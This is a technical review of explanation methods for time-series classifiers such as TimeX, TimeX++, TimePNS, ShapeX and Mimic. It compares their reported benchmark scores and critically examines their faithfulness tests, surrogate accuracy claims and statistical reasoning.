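
### TimeX on artificial patterns and heartbeats

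Queen and colleagues built four artificial datasets with planted patterns. In FreqShapes, spikes point up or down and recur every 10 or 17 steps. SeqComb-UV contains rising and falling stretches in one signal, and SeqComb-MV spreads them over four signals. In LowVar, the pattern is a stretch with unusually little variation. They also used heartbeat recordings (ECGs) and treated the QRS complex, the sharp main spike of each beat, as the correct answer.

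The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which depends only on how a map ranks the inputs. The classifier was a Transformer.

| AUPRC | FreqShapes | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.220 | 0.442 | 0.314 | 0.139 | 0.328 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.752 | 0.576 | 0.330 | 0.869 | 0.418 |
| TimeX | 0.832 | 0.712 | 0.688 | 0.867 | 0.472 |

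The other comparison methods were WinIT, CoRTX (a trained explainer that approximates Shapley values) and SGT + Grad, which changes how the classifier learns. SGT + Grad came closest to TimeX on SeqComb-MV, with 0.489. When a recurrent network replaced the Transformer on that dataset, TimeX failed to converge and scored 0.130, below all three other methods in that test.

Neither of the two main losses works alone. On SeqComb-MV, matching only similarities scored 0.076 and matching only predictions scored 0.079, compared with 0.688 for matching both. Queen and colleagues conclude that an explainer has to match the classifier at several levels. The exact form of the similarity loss matters less. On heartbeat data, a common alternative that pulls each masked series towards its own original embedding scored 0.477, slightly more than TimeX.

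On datasets without known answers, explanations were tested by hiding the lowest-ranked readings and measuring how well the rest supported classification. TimeX matched or beat Dynamask on the real datasets PAM and Epilepsy and on Boiler, a simulated dataset of heating faults. Its largest lead was on Boiler, where classification was 27.8 percent better on average.

### TimeX++ and the information bottleneck

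Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TIMEX++*, drop the retrained copy and query the original classifier. They start from the information bottleneck, a principle for finding a part X′ of the series X that reveals much about the label Y but little about the rest of X:

maximise I(X′; Y) − α × I(X; X′)

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and α sets the balance.

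The second term can favour long explanations, because one precise reading may contain more information than many coarse ones. Liu and colleagues therefore penalise the number of kept readings instead. They also penalise the entropy of the probabilities, which should push each probability towards 0 or 1. They then rewrite the two penalties as the formula that TimeX uses, but this step reverses the sign of the entropy term. With their usual setting of r = 0.5, the formula doesn't penalise the number of kept readings, and it favours probabilities near 0.5 over those near 0 or 1.

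A small network then receives the mask and the complete series and generates an altered series. Three losses train it together with the mask generator:

- The classifier should return the same class probabilities for the altered series as for the original.
- The altered series should, as a group, have the same distribution as real ones.
- Each altered series should stay close to a reference in which random values replace the hidden readings.

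Liu and colleagues describe the classifier as a black box and criticize TimeX for needing the classifier's architecture and parameters. TimeX++ doesn't need those, but training it requires the classifier's gradients.

### How an explainer can cheat

An explainer can pass on the answer instead of the evidence. Liu and colleagues give the example of series whose values are all +1 or −1, where the label is 1 if one particular value is positive. Suppose this is the third value:

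| Series | Label | An honest explainer keeps | A cheating explainer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 1 | Third value, +1 | Second value, −1 |
| −1, +1, −1, +1 | 0 | Third value, −1 | Second value, +1 |

The cheating explainer keeps a −1 whenever the label is 1 and a +1 whenever it is 0. Anyone who knows this code can read the label off a single value, so the kept value contains full information about the label, but it doesn't show which value determines the label. The shape of the mask can also serve as a code. For example, an explainer might keep the first hour for patients the network predicts will die and the last hour for everyone else.

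A code only works if the model that receives the masked series can learn it. TimeX's copy can, because it trains together with the mask generator. The copy also has to reproduce similarities between patients, so a code for the label alone isn't enough, but a richer code might be. The original classifier can't learn a new code because its parameters are fixed. In the example, it would base its prediction on the third value, which the cheating explainer has replaced with a random one.

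TimeX++ therefore closes one loophole, but its generator creates another because it sees the hidden readings, as ExtrMask's network does, and could copy the decisive ones. Only the penalty for deviating from the reference discourages this, and it is weak for a single reading. For example, if the decisive reading in a series of 200 steps lies two standard deviations from the average, restoring it instead of inserting the average adds 2² / 200 = 0.02 to the loss, while a changed prediction can add up to 0.69.

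The ablations show how much each safeguard contributes:

| AUPRC | FreqShapes | SeqComb-MV | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete TimeX++ | 0.891 | 0.759 | 0.660 |
| Without the penalty for straying from the reference | 0.194 | 0.069 | 0.152 |
| Without the match to the real distribution | 0.830 | 0.748 | 0.642 |
| Without the classifier's predictions | 0.225 | 0.095 | 0.621 |

Without the reference penalty, the generator can return the complete series no matter what the mask hides, and the maps become useless. The penalty therefore stops the generator from copying the whole series, though the scores can't show whether it also stops it from restoring a few hidden readings. Matching the real distribution helps much less than the penalty does.

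A high score on these heartbeats is poor evidence of faithfulness. In the last row, an explainer that never received the classifier's predictions still scored 0.621, well above TimeX's 0.472. The QRS complex is the most prominent part of a heartbeat, so a network can probably find it without any information about the classifier.

Users could look for a class code in the masks by training a simple model to predict the class from the mask alone. High accuracy wouldn't prove that the explainer uses such a code, because correct masks also differ between classes. In FreqShapes, they mark spikes 10 steps apart for some classes and 17 for others. A more informative test skips the generator, fills the unselected readings with ordinary replacement values and runs the original classifier. If the prediction changes, the selected readings were not sufficient with those replacements, although the unnatural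 input may have contributed to the change.

### How much better is TimeX++?

In Liu and colleagues' own comparison, TimeX++ had a higher AUPRC than TimeX on all five datasets with known answers. They evidently copied the TimeX figures for the Transformer from Queen and colleagues, since the two sets match to four decimals, including the error margins. But each team trained its own classifiers, and Liu and colleagues' was more accurate on FreqShapes, so part of the difference in AUPRC may come from the classifier.

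For convolutional networks (CNNs), which scan a series for local patterns, Liu and colleagues reported new figures for TimeX on two datasets:

| AUPRC | TimeX, according to Queen and colleagues | TimeX, according to Liu and colleagues | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, FreqShapes | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.891 |
| Transformer, ECG | 0.472 | 0.472 | 0.660 |
| CNN, FreqShapes | 0.994 | 0.749 | 0.913 |
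| CNN, SeqComb-MV | 0.702 | 0.702 | 0.782 |
| CNN, ECG | 0.784 | 0.640 | 0.673 |

With CNNs, the scores originally reported for TimeX on FreqShapes and ECG are higher than any TimeX++ achieved, so which method looks better depends on the training run. *TimeSAE* (2026) reports that its explainer beats TimeX++ on every real dataset it includes, again in its own comparison.

On five real datasets, Liu and colleagues replaced the tenth of the readings ranked most important with averages or zeros. TimeX++ caused the largest drop in classification performance in seven of the ten comparisons. The replacement value often mattered more than the method. For TimeX++ on Epilepsy, the AUROC was 0.845 after inserting averages and 0.355 after inserting zeros. The section on removing and keeping inputs covers a 2025 re-test of TimeX and TimeX++ by other researchers.

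Liu and colleagues also explained a classifier that predicts floods on the Miami River from 13 input signals. They cite TimeX++'s highlighting of rain, open gates and high water at several stations as evidence in its favour. However, they labelled a week as a flood if the water at station S1 passed a threshold during that week, and the level at S1 is one of the inputs, so a classifier could use that level and ignore the rain and the gates. The map is plausible, but the case study doesn't test whether it is faithful.

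### Counterfactuals inside the mask

In August 2026, *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* extended TimeX++ to counterfactuals, altered series that the classifier assigns to a different class. An unrestricted search for such a series may find faint noise that happens to fool the classifier. The extension therefore allows changes only where the mask is 1:

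counterfactual = x + m × change

A dedicated network proposes the change. During training, a sample from the target class adds some variation, and a penalty discourages changes outside the mask.

The paper trains the mask for counterfactuals separately from the importance map, with r = 0.1 instead of 0.5. A doctor who sees both is therefore looking at two different masks, so a successful counterfactual doesn't verify the importance map, although the paper presents it as causal verification. It does show that the classifier responds to changes inside the counterfactual's mask, but changes elsewhere might have worked as well.

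The authors compared the method with four others. On heartbeats, with a chosen target class, they obtained:

| Method | Reached the target class | Readings changed | Average change over all readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 100% | 100% | 0.28 |
| AB-CF | 100% | 70% | 0.19 |
| CONFETTI | 98% | 29% | 0.08 |
| M-CELS | 23% | 2% | 0.01 |
| TimeX++ | 85% | 8% | 0.25 |

TimeX++ changes few readings, but by a lot. Dividing the last column by the share of readings changed gives a change of about 3 per changed reading, roughly ten times as much as for CoMTE, AB-CF and CONFETTI. The resulting series may not look like a real heartbeat.

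The paper states that its distribution penalty "mathematically eliminates" the out-of-distribution problem, but it reports measurements only for the series generated for importance maps, not for the counterfactuals. Even those series had a divergence from real data of 0.538 on LowVar, only slightly less than the 0.571 for plain averages.

TimeX++ needed less than a tenth of a second for one FreqShapes test set, while AB-CF needed 39 seconds and CONFETTI almost two hours. These times exclude training, which takes longer with more classes. With random noise at half of the time steps, more than 80 percent of the counterfactuals still reached the target class on FreqShapes and LowVar.

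### TimePNS: adding necessity

TimeX and TimeX++ look for readings that preserve the prediction, and these need not be necessary. *Beyond Sufficiency*, from July 2026, adds a test of necessity in a method named TimePNS. It gives the example of an electrocardiogram during a heart attack. A part of the curve called the ST segment is raised in the leads that face the damaged area and often lowered in the opposite leads. Both changes predict a heart attack, but suppose the classifier relies on the raised segment:

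| Selected readings | Prediction if only these remain | Prediction if these are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Raised segment | Heart attack | Normal |
| Lowered segment | Normal | Heart attack |
| Both | Heart attack | Normal |
| Entire recording | Heart attack | Normal |

According to the paper, either segment alone could preserve the prediction, and only the necessity test separates them. This can't be right for a classifier that uses only the raised segment, because the lowered segment alone leads to a different prediction and so already fails a sound sufficiency test. The lowered segment could pass if a generator or a retrained copy of the classifier inferred the missing raised segment from it. If the classifier itself accepted either segment, neither would be necessary.

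The paper adapts three probabilities from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that keeping only the selected readings preserves the prediction, given that hiding them changes it.
- The probability of necessity is the chance that hiding the selected readings changes the prediction, given that keeping only them preserves it.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance that both happen.

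The outcomes are random because the definitions draw a random replacement value independently for each reading. Keeping the selection replaces the readings outside it, and hiding the selection replaces the readings inside it, so for a single series the two outcomes are independent. Suppose keeping the selection preserves the prediction in 80 percent of draws and hiding it changes the prediction in 70 percent. The PNS is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, the probability of sufficiency is 0.56 / 0.7 = 0.8, and the probability of necessity is 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7. The last two equal the original 80 and 70 percent, so the conditions in their definitions make no difference.

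A mask can have a perfect PNS and still include readings that don't matter. In the heart-attack table, the raised segment, the pair and the entire recording all have a PNS of 1. Only a penalty on mask size can remove the unnecessary readings.

### Interventions on latent factors

Optimising the PNS directly would take too much computation, so TimePNS trains in two stages. Both stages use the classifier's gradients.

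In the first stage, a mask generator like TimeX's learns masks that preserve the original classifier's prediction when random values replace the hidden readings. A second network, trained alongside it, learns to describe each series by a few latent factors, which are unobserved quantities that drive the signals. For example, blood loss could lower a patient's blood pressure and raise the heart rate. This network also learns how the factors influence one another, both at the same time step and later.

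In the second stage, the program sets one factor at one time step to a reference value and computes the effects. If half of each hour's value carries over to the next hour, lowering a factor by 2 lowers it by 1 an hour later and by 0.5 an hour after that. A decoder turns the altered factors back into signals, which the classifier evaluates. The factor's necessity score is the drop in the predicted class's probability, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 gives a score of 0.6. Increases in probability count as zero.

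These scores train a gate that strengthens or weakens each factor over time, and the gated factors help refine the mask. The training compares only the pattern of the scores over time, not their size, so a factor with scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 sets the same target as one with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. To distinguish the decisive factor from the nearly irrelevant one, the training must rely on a separate loss that preserves the prediction after gating.

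The interventions are meaningful only under strong assumptions. The signals must arise from the latent factors, with independent random influences on each factor. Within a time step, the factors must influence each other in a fixed order without loops, and delayed effects must fall within a chosen window. The program also approximates all effects as linear, which is less reliable for large changes. The learned factors must also correspond to the real ones, which nobody can check for a hospital record.

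Even then, a factor can be necessary without every reading it affects being necessary. In the heart-attack example, the same damage causes both the raised and the lowered segment. If the network represents the damage as one factor, intervening on it changes both segments, so the score can't show which one the classifier uses.

### TimePNS in its authors' tests

The authors tested TimePNS against six methods on three artificial datasets. Their AUPRC scores again depend on who ran TimeX++:

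| AUPRC | SeqComb-MV | LowVar | FreqShapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimePNS | 0.746 | 0.919 | 0.857 |
| TimeX++, according to *Beyond Sufficiency* | 0.666 | 0.896 | 0.829 |
| TimeX++, according to Liu and colleagues | 0.759 | 0.947 | 0.891 |

TimePNS wins all three comparisons against the first set of TimeX++ scores and loses all three against the second.

A test on real data is more informative because it compares the methods only where they disagree. It takes the top quarter of readings from TimePNS and from either TimeX or TimeX++, then replaces the readings that only one of the two selected. Replacing those selected only by TimePNS changed the prediction more in five of six comparisons. The second training stage also improved sufficiency and necessity on all three real datasets, so the interventions appear to help even if their assumptions hold only roughly.

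In one brain recording, TimeX, TimeX++ and TimePNS each selected half of the time steps, and keeping only that half preserved the classifier's prediction. Hiding the selected half lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS, but by only 0.001 for TimeX. TimeX's selection was therefore enough to preserve the prediction but was not the only evidence for it.

A hospital that wants the speed of a trained explainer can run the same check on a sample of its own patients. It can also fit separate preservation and deletion masks to that sample and see whether they select readings that the trained explainer misses. These comparisons concern individual readings. *ShapeX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead builds explanations from shapelets, which are characteristic subsequences, because many successful classifiers rely on them.

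## Building subsequence explanations and surrogate classifiers from a map

An importance map of the hospital record contains 1,488 scores, but a doctor would rather read that the heart rate rose steeply between hours 30 and 36. *Sparseness-optimized feature importance for time series classification* notes that when explanations mark too much, experts need more mental effort to find the relevant features.

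Short stretches are also easier to compare across patients. If the same steep rise appears in the explanations of hundreds of patients who the network predicts will die, it may be a shapelet for that class. A few shapelets can describe a whole class, and a rule such as "predict death if the record contains this rise" can serve as a surrogate classifier. However, each step from the map to the surrogate involves choices that have nothing to do with the original classifier, so the surrogate can be accurate and readable but still work quite differently from the model it is supposed to explain.

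### From scores to stretches

The usual first step is to set a threshold and keep the readings above it. Take the importance of one signal over ten hours:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A program might then join stretches that are only one hour apart and drop any that are still shorter than two hours. The result depends heavily on the threshold:

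| Threshold | Hours above it | After joining and dropping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2–8 and 10 | 2–10 |
| 0.5 | 3–4, 6–7 and 10 | 3–7 |
| 0.75 | 4 and 6 | 4–6 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the explanation includes hour 5, which has a low score, and omits hour 10, which has a higher one. This may be sensible if the classifier responds to the whole shape, but the map alone isn't enough to confirm that. A fixed threshold also selects some part of the series from every rescaled map, even when no part mattered much.

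Binary masks need no threshold. *Beyond Sufficiency* defines an explanation as a set of subsequences, but its mask has a separate entry for every reading, so a subsequence can be a single reading. CGS-Mask builds its mask from strips, which are already runs of consecutive readings.

*Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* (Paredes Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues, 2025) uses a sliding window instead. Its method, CONFETTI, looks for the window with the highest total importance. In the example, this is hours 6–7 for a two-hour window and hours 4–6 for a three-hour one. CONFETTI replaces the values in the window with those from a similar series of another class, and lengthens the window until the classifier's confidence in that class is high enough, so the classifier's response determines the length. But the map used to choose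 the window belongs to the other series, and one window can't represent two patterns that lie far apart.

### Comparing shapes by dynamic time warping

To find recurring shapes, a program has to measure how similar two segments are. Comparing them hour by hour works poorly if the same shape comes slightly earlier in one patient than in another. Dynamic time warping (DTW) first stretches and compresses the time axis so that the two segments match as well as possible, then adds up the remaining differences.

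Take the sequences A = 0, 0, 3, 0 and B = 0, 2, 0, 0. Both contain one peak, but B's is lower and comes one step earlier. Hour by hour, the differences add up to 0 + 2 + 3 + 0 = 5. For DTW, the program fills in a table with a row for each value of A and a column for each value of B:

cell = difference between the two values + smallest of the cells above, to the left and diagonally above left

| | B: 0 | B: 2 | B: 0 | B: 0 |
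|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: 0** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **A: 0** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **A: 3** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| **A: 0** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom right cell contains the DTW distance, which is 1. The best alignment matches A's first two zeros to B's first zero and A's peak to B's, so only the peaks' difference in height adds to the distance. Hour-by-hour comparison is the special case in which the path runs down the diagonal, as *COHORTNEY* (2021) points out.

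The number of cells in the table is the product of the two lengths. Searching a long series for every stretch that resembles a given pattern takes much longer if the program compares each stretch separately. *Visual Analysis of Multiple Dynamic Sensitivities along Ascending Trajectories in the Atmosphere* (2022) therefore uses the SPRING algorithm to search curves from weather simulations. For a series of 1,000 steps and a pattern of 50, SPRING's running time is proportional to 1,000 × 50, while comparing each stretch separately takes time proportional to 1,000³ × 50.

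Once a program has typical shapes for each class, it can compare a new series with all of them and choose the class of the closest match. DTW suits classes that differ in shape, but it can hide differences in timing. For example, the main sign of first-degree heart block in an electrocardiogram is a longer delay between two waves, and DTW can shrink this delay while adding almost nothing to the distance it computes.

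### How Mimic extracts its subsequences

Mimic builds a surrogate from a map in this way. Wang and Cook convert each class's importance map to binary by changing every nonzero score to 1. They multiply the series by this binary map and split each signal wherever the result is zero. Their rescaled data never reaches zero, so a zero can only come from the map. They then use DTW to search the remaining pieces for repeated patterns. Mimic treats each signal separately, so a subsequence can't show that two signals changed together.

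The rule keeps every reading whose importance is above zero, which is almost all of them. A reading's importance is a sum of the class probabilities from all masks that keep it. A neural network normally gives every class a positive probability, so a single mask that keeps the reading makes its importance positive. If masks keep half of the readings, the chance that 20 masks all hide a particular reading is about one in a million, and such methods typically use thousands of masks.

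In the earlier four-point example where only point 2 matters, the scores are 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and Mimic's rule keeps all four points. In a real dataset, the binary map would be almost all ones for every class, so nothing would split the signals. In EigenWorms, which Wang and Cook used, each signal would remain a single stretch of 17,984 steps. The program would then search the raw data for repeated patterns, and the subsequences would hardly depend on the classifier.

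This is inferred from the published formulas, and the actual program may use a higher threshold. With Banzhaf values instead, the scores of irrelevant readings would centre on zero, but a threshold of zero would still be too low because sampling error would put about half of them above it. In the four-point example with 1,000 masks, a threshold of 0.05 (two standard errors) would remove nearly all the irrelevant readings and keep point 2.

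Wang and Cook say very little about the final classification. They don't report how many subsequences Mimic keeps, how long they are, how similar two stretches must be to count as a repetition, or how a match leads to a class. Their pseudocode ends with the list of subsequences and passes the shape generator an undefined variable, ValueSequence. The labels are also an input, but it is unclear whether these are the true classes or the classifier's predictions. If they are the true classes, the surrogate would be a new classifier for the same task instead of an imitation of the original.

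### Mimic's results on 26 datasets

Wang and Cook tested Mimic on the 26 datasets with series of equal length in a public archive of 30. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Classifier | Original | Mimic's imitation |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | 69.76 | 69.21 |
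| LSTM-FCN | 69.10 | 68.48 |
| Rocket | 72.12 | 70.90 |
| HIVE-COTE | 72.23 | 70.85 |
| RISE (random interval spectral ensemble) | 65.15 | 64.83 |
| Decision tree | 42.68 | 65.56 |

A shapelet classifier trained directly on the data averaged 69.50, slightly higher than the model trained to imitate InceptionTime. On these averages, imitating that network doesn't help someone who only wants an accurate model based on readable shapes.

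The results also complicate the inference about the binary map. On EigenWorms, the imitation of InceptionTime reached 43.27 percent accuracy and that of Rocket 85.42 percent, each within about one point of its original. If the subsequences and the matching depended only on the data, every imitation would have about the same accuracy on a given dataset, so the classifier must influence the result somewhere. Perhaps the matching step learns from the classifier's predictions, or the program runs the classifier on the masked series. In the second case, a map of ones would leave the series unchanged, and the imitation would automatically be as accurate as the original. Either way, the close accuracies wouldn't show that the subsequences explain the classifier.

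The statistical claims don't fit the results either. Wang and Cook write that the imitations differed significantly from the original on only one dataset, FaceDetection, but their table marks four significant differences for InceptionTime and five for LSTM-FCN. One of the four is on ERing, where InceptionTime and its imitation have the same accuracy, 92.10 percent. The largest gap, two percentage points on SelfRegulationSCP1, is not marked as significant.

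For all datasets together, they report a p-value of 0.45, without naming the test, and conclude that the accuracies are statistically similar. But a non-significant result only means that the data can't rule out a difference of zero, and they may not rule out a large difference either. The AtrialFibrillation dataset has only 30 recordings, so a gap of ten percentage points amounts to three recordings and could easily be chance. To show that two accuracies are equivalent, one has to set the largest acceptable difference in advance, say one percentage point, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

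A paired comparison of the published figures gives a different result. InceptionTime's imitation was less accurate on 20 datasets, more accurate on two and equally accurate on four. If neither had an advantage, a split this uneven would occur about once in 8,000 times. The average loss is 0.54 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.8. The imitation is therefore reliably less accurate, but the loss is small enough that it would pass an equivalence test with a limit of one point.

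### Equal accuracy is not imitation

Accuracy compares each model with the true classes. The agreement rate compares the surrogate with the classifier, which is what matters for an imitation. Suppose both are right on 70 of 100 inputs, and there are two classes:

| | Both right | Only classifier right | Only surrogate right | Both wrong | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mistakes | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100% |
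| Unrelated mistakes | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 58% |
| No shared mistakes | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40% |

All three surrogates have the same accuracy, but the last one disagrees with the classifier more often than not.

Wang and Cook don't report agreement rates, but the accuracies they report limit what those rates could be. Two classifiers with accuracies a and b must agree on at least a + b − 1 of the cases and at most 1 − |a − b|. Averaged over the datasets, these limits put the agreement between InceptionTime and its imitation anywhere from about 47 to 99 percent.

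For the decision tree, even the highest possible agreement with its surrogate is low. On BasicMotions, which has four classes, the tree was right 33.10 percent of the time and its surrogate 99.20 percent. They can agree on at most 33.9 percent of cases, which would require the surrogate to be right wherever the tree is right and to repeat the tree's mistakes in the 0.80 percent it gets wrong. Across all 26 datasets, average agreement can be at most about 75 percent.

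Wang and Cook acknowledge that Mimic imitates the tree poorly. They blame the vague map and describe the result as "closer to DTW instead of decision tree". The tree may also have been faulty, since its accuracy on SelfRegulationSCP1, which has only two classes, was 20.38 percent, far below chance.

Płudowski, Spinnato and colleagues (2025), in *MASCOTS*, report both measures. They translate short stretches of a series into words made of low, medium and high values, count the words, and train a small neural network on the counts to reproduce the black box's predictions. InceptionTime was again the black box:

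| Dataset | InceptionTime's accuracy | Surrogate's agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| BasicMotions | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Epilepsy | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Earthquakes | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| RacketSports | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Cricket | 0.24 | 0.60 |

On BasicMotions, the surrogate reproduced all of the network's predictions, half of which were wrong. A network this inaccurate may be easy to imitate, for instance if it assigns most inputs to one class. In Wang and Cook's test, InceptionTime correctly classified every BasicMotions series and 99 percent of Cricket series, so the networks that Płudowski and colleagues trained were unusually inaccurate.

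Two classifiers can also agree often without one imitating the other. In Wang and Cook's test, Rocket classified 99 percent of the BasicMotions series correctly and therefore agreed with InceptionTime on 99 percent of them, although neither was designed to imitate the other.

### ShapeX: learned shapelets and Shapley values

ShapeX reverses the order. Huang and colleagues first learn typical shapes, then use them to divide a series into pieces, and finally measure how much each piece matters to the classifier.

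ShapeX slides each shapelet along the series and calculates how well it matches at every time step. It converts the matches into activations that add up to 1 across the shapelets. Training adjusts the shapelets so that the activations predict the class, each shapelet resembles the stretch it matches best, and the shapelets differ from one another. To explain a new series, ShapeX cuts out the stretches where a shapelet's activation exceeds a threshold.

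Because the activations always add up to 1, they show which shapelet fits best but not whether any of them fits well. With four shapelets, at least one has an activation of 0.25 or more at every time step, even on a flat line. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore assign every time step to some segment.

The next step hides segments in different combinations, replacing each hidden one with a straight line between its ends. ShapeX scores the segments by their Shapley values, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. A segment's Shapley value is its average effect on the classifier's output over all orders in which one could add the segments. Suppose the probability of the class is 0.1 when both of two segments are hidden, 0.3 with only A, 0.1 with only B, and 0.9 with both:

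| Order | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B, then A | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two values add up to 0.8, which is the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Like the Banzhaf value, they don't distinguish redundant segments from jointly necessary ones.

Ten segments can be combined in 1,024 ways and 20 in more than a million, so Huang and colleagues consider only combinations of segments connected to the one they are scoring. This reduces the computation but may miss interactions between distant patterns.

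They tested ShapeX on four artificial datasets with planted patterns and on heartbeats. In the datasets whose names end in E, the patterns are as high as the surrounding wave, and in those ending in H they are higher. The table gives the results for a Transformer classifier:

| AUPRC | MCC-E | MCC-H | MTC-E | MTC-H | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best other method | 0.476 (CoRTX) | 0.639 (TimeX++) | 0.248 (TimeX) | 0.390 (TimeX++) | 0.660 (TimeX++) |
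| ShapeX | 0.641 | 0.811 | 0.610 | 0.679 | 0.723 |

TimeX and TimeX++ did much worse when the patterns didn't stand out in height. Huang and colleagues conclude that these methods tend to highlight unusual values, whether or not those values are relevant to the class. ShapeX also had the best average result when the researchers hid the lowest-ranked time steps in 112 real datasets.

A good match with the planted patterns may come from the shapelets alone. According to the published training formulas, ShapeX trains the shapelets on the true classes and uses the classifier only to calculate the Shapley values. Huang and colleagues also tried using the activations themselves as the importance map, without the segments and their Shapley values. This map scored 0.698 on the heartbeats, higher than TimeX++, apparently without using the classifier. The complete method scored 0.723, so the step that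 makes ShapeX an explanation of the classifier added only 0.025. That step did help capture whole patterns, raising AUR from 0.385 to 0.696.

If the classifier relies on something that no shapelet covers, such as a recording fault, ShapeX can't report it as a segment. Huang and colleagues present the Shapley values as causal, in the sense that they measure how keeping or hiding a segment affects the model's output. Any method that changes the input and records the output is causal in this sense, and the measured effect still depends on the replacement value. The published version handles only one signal, and the user must choose the number and length of the shapelets and the threshold.

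### When the same shape means different things

ShapeX looks for the same shapes in every series, regardless of what the rest of the series is like. But the meaning of a shape can depend on its context. For example, a spike in heart rate may be normal during exercise and alarming at rest. *CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second network that summarises the whole series and uses that summary to adjust the weight of each shapelet. As in ShapeX, the resulting segments are then given Shapley values using the black-box classifier.

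On the four artificial datasets, CoLaX reached an average AUPRC of 0.888, compared with 0.685 for ShapeX. When Zhang and colleagues gave every series the same shapelet weights, CoLaX's average fell to 0.637, so adapting the weights to each series is important. The learned shapes can matter less. On MCC-E, replacing them with random shapes lowered CoLaX's score only from 0.933 to 0.888. The shapes in such a dictionary are therefore not necessarily patterns the classifier uses.

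On heartbeats, CoLaX had a slightly higher AUPRC (0.741) than ShapeX, but ShapeX was better on the other two measures. Zhang and colleagues also inspected the part of ShapeX that predicts classes during training. In their example, it concentrated on the end of the recording and labelled an abnormal beat as normal. They stress that these predictions don't come from the black box, but the example shows how a shapelet learner can pick up its own shortcut, which then determines where ShapeX cuts the series.

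### LASTS and other local surrogates

A surrogate for a single prediction has an easier task than one for the whole classifier. *Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer* (Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) proposes LASTS, which needs only the classifier's labels. LASTS uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a series into a few numbers and reconstruct it. It varies these numbers until it finds a similar series that the classifier assigns to another class. It then generates 500 series around that one, has the classifier label them, and records which typical subsequences each contains. A decision tree trained on these records yields a rule.

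In one example, the rule assigns a series to the class "bell" if it contains a certain rising stretch. A rule can also refer to a subsequence that is absent, which highlighting the original curve can't show. But the autoencoder smooths the series. In the example it reduces 128 values to two numbers, so the rule can't show that the classifier relies on fine detail lost in the reconstruction.

Spinnato and colleagues measure how often the trees agree with the black box, which they call fidelity. On four datasets and two classifiers, one version of the local trees agreed on 98 to 100 percent of the series. Global trees built from the same type of subsequence agreed on 78 to 97 percent, and global trees built from learned shapelets agreed on as few as 69 percent.

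A high score is easier to get with local trees than with a global tree. A global tree has to label all the test series, while each local tree labels only the series it was built to explain. A local tree that always predicted the class of its own series would score 100 percent. Labelling new variations of that series would be a harder test.

*LOMATCE* fits a linear surrogate to the classifier's outputs on altered versions of one series, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The surrogate's features are rises, falls, peaks and troughs. *LOMATCE* uses fidelity measures to compare the surrogate with the classifier. Zhang and colleagues mention the related methods LIMESegment, which perturbs whole segments, and InteDisUX, which combines neighbouring scores into longer segments.

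In *Implet*, Meng, Kan and colleagues (2025) stay closer to the original map. They join high-scoring points into subsequences and group similar ones by DTW. They then compare how removing a subsequence affects the classifier with how removing a random stretch of the same length does, instead of measuring an agreement rate. The random stretch is a useful baseline because removing any long stretch may change the output. They also warn that a surrogate based on shapelets may capture patterns in the data that the model doesn't use.

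The same warning applies to a check in *EXCODER* (2026), which searches the training data for an explanation's subsequence and counts how often it occurs with the same label. A high percentage means that the subsequence is typical of the class, but the classifier could still have ignored it. The percentage is also less reliable for longer subsequences because they have far fewer matches.

### A test for surrogates

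Researchers should train a surrogate on the classifier's predictions, then measure how often the two agree on series that were not used to train either model. To judge this rate, they need a comparison model of the same design trained on the true classes. If the comparison model agrees with the classifier just as often, the surrogate's agreement is not evidence that it imitates the classifier.

The series that the classifier gets wrong are the most informative. Suppose a network predicts death or survival for 1,000 new patients and is right about 900 of them:

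| | Agrees where the network is right | Agrees where the network is wrong | Agreement rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 870 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 89% | 95% |
| Surrogate | 855 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 93.5% | 87.5% |

The overall agreement rates are fairly close, but the surrogate reproduces four times as many of the network's mistakes. It is also the less accurate of the two, because a faithful surrogate has to repeat the network's mistakes.

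When signals are redundant, like the heart rate and the pulse, agreement between the surrogate and the network on ordinary patients can't show which signal the network uses. Researchers also have to alter the series and check whether both models respond in the same way. On six datasets with one signal, Płudowski and colleagues' surrogates agreed with the network 93 percent of the time on average. But when their program rewrote the surrogate's most important patterns, up to 20 times per series, the network's prediction changed in fewer than half of the cases. Some of the changes may have been too small.

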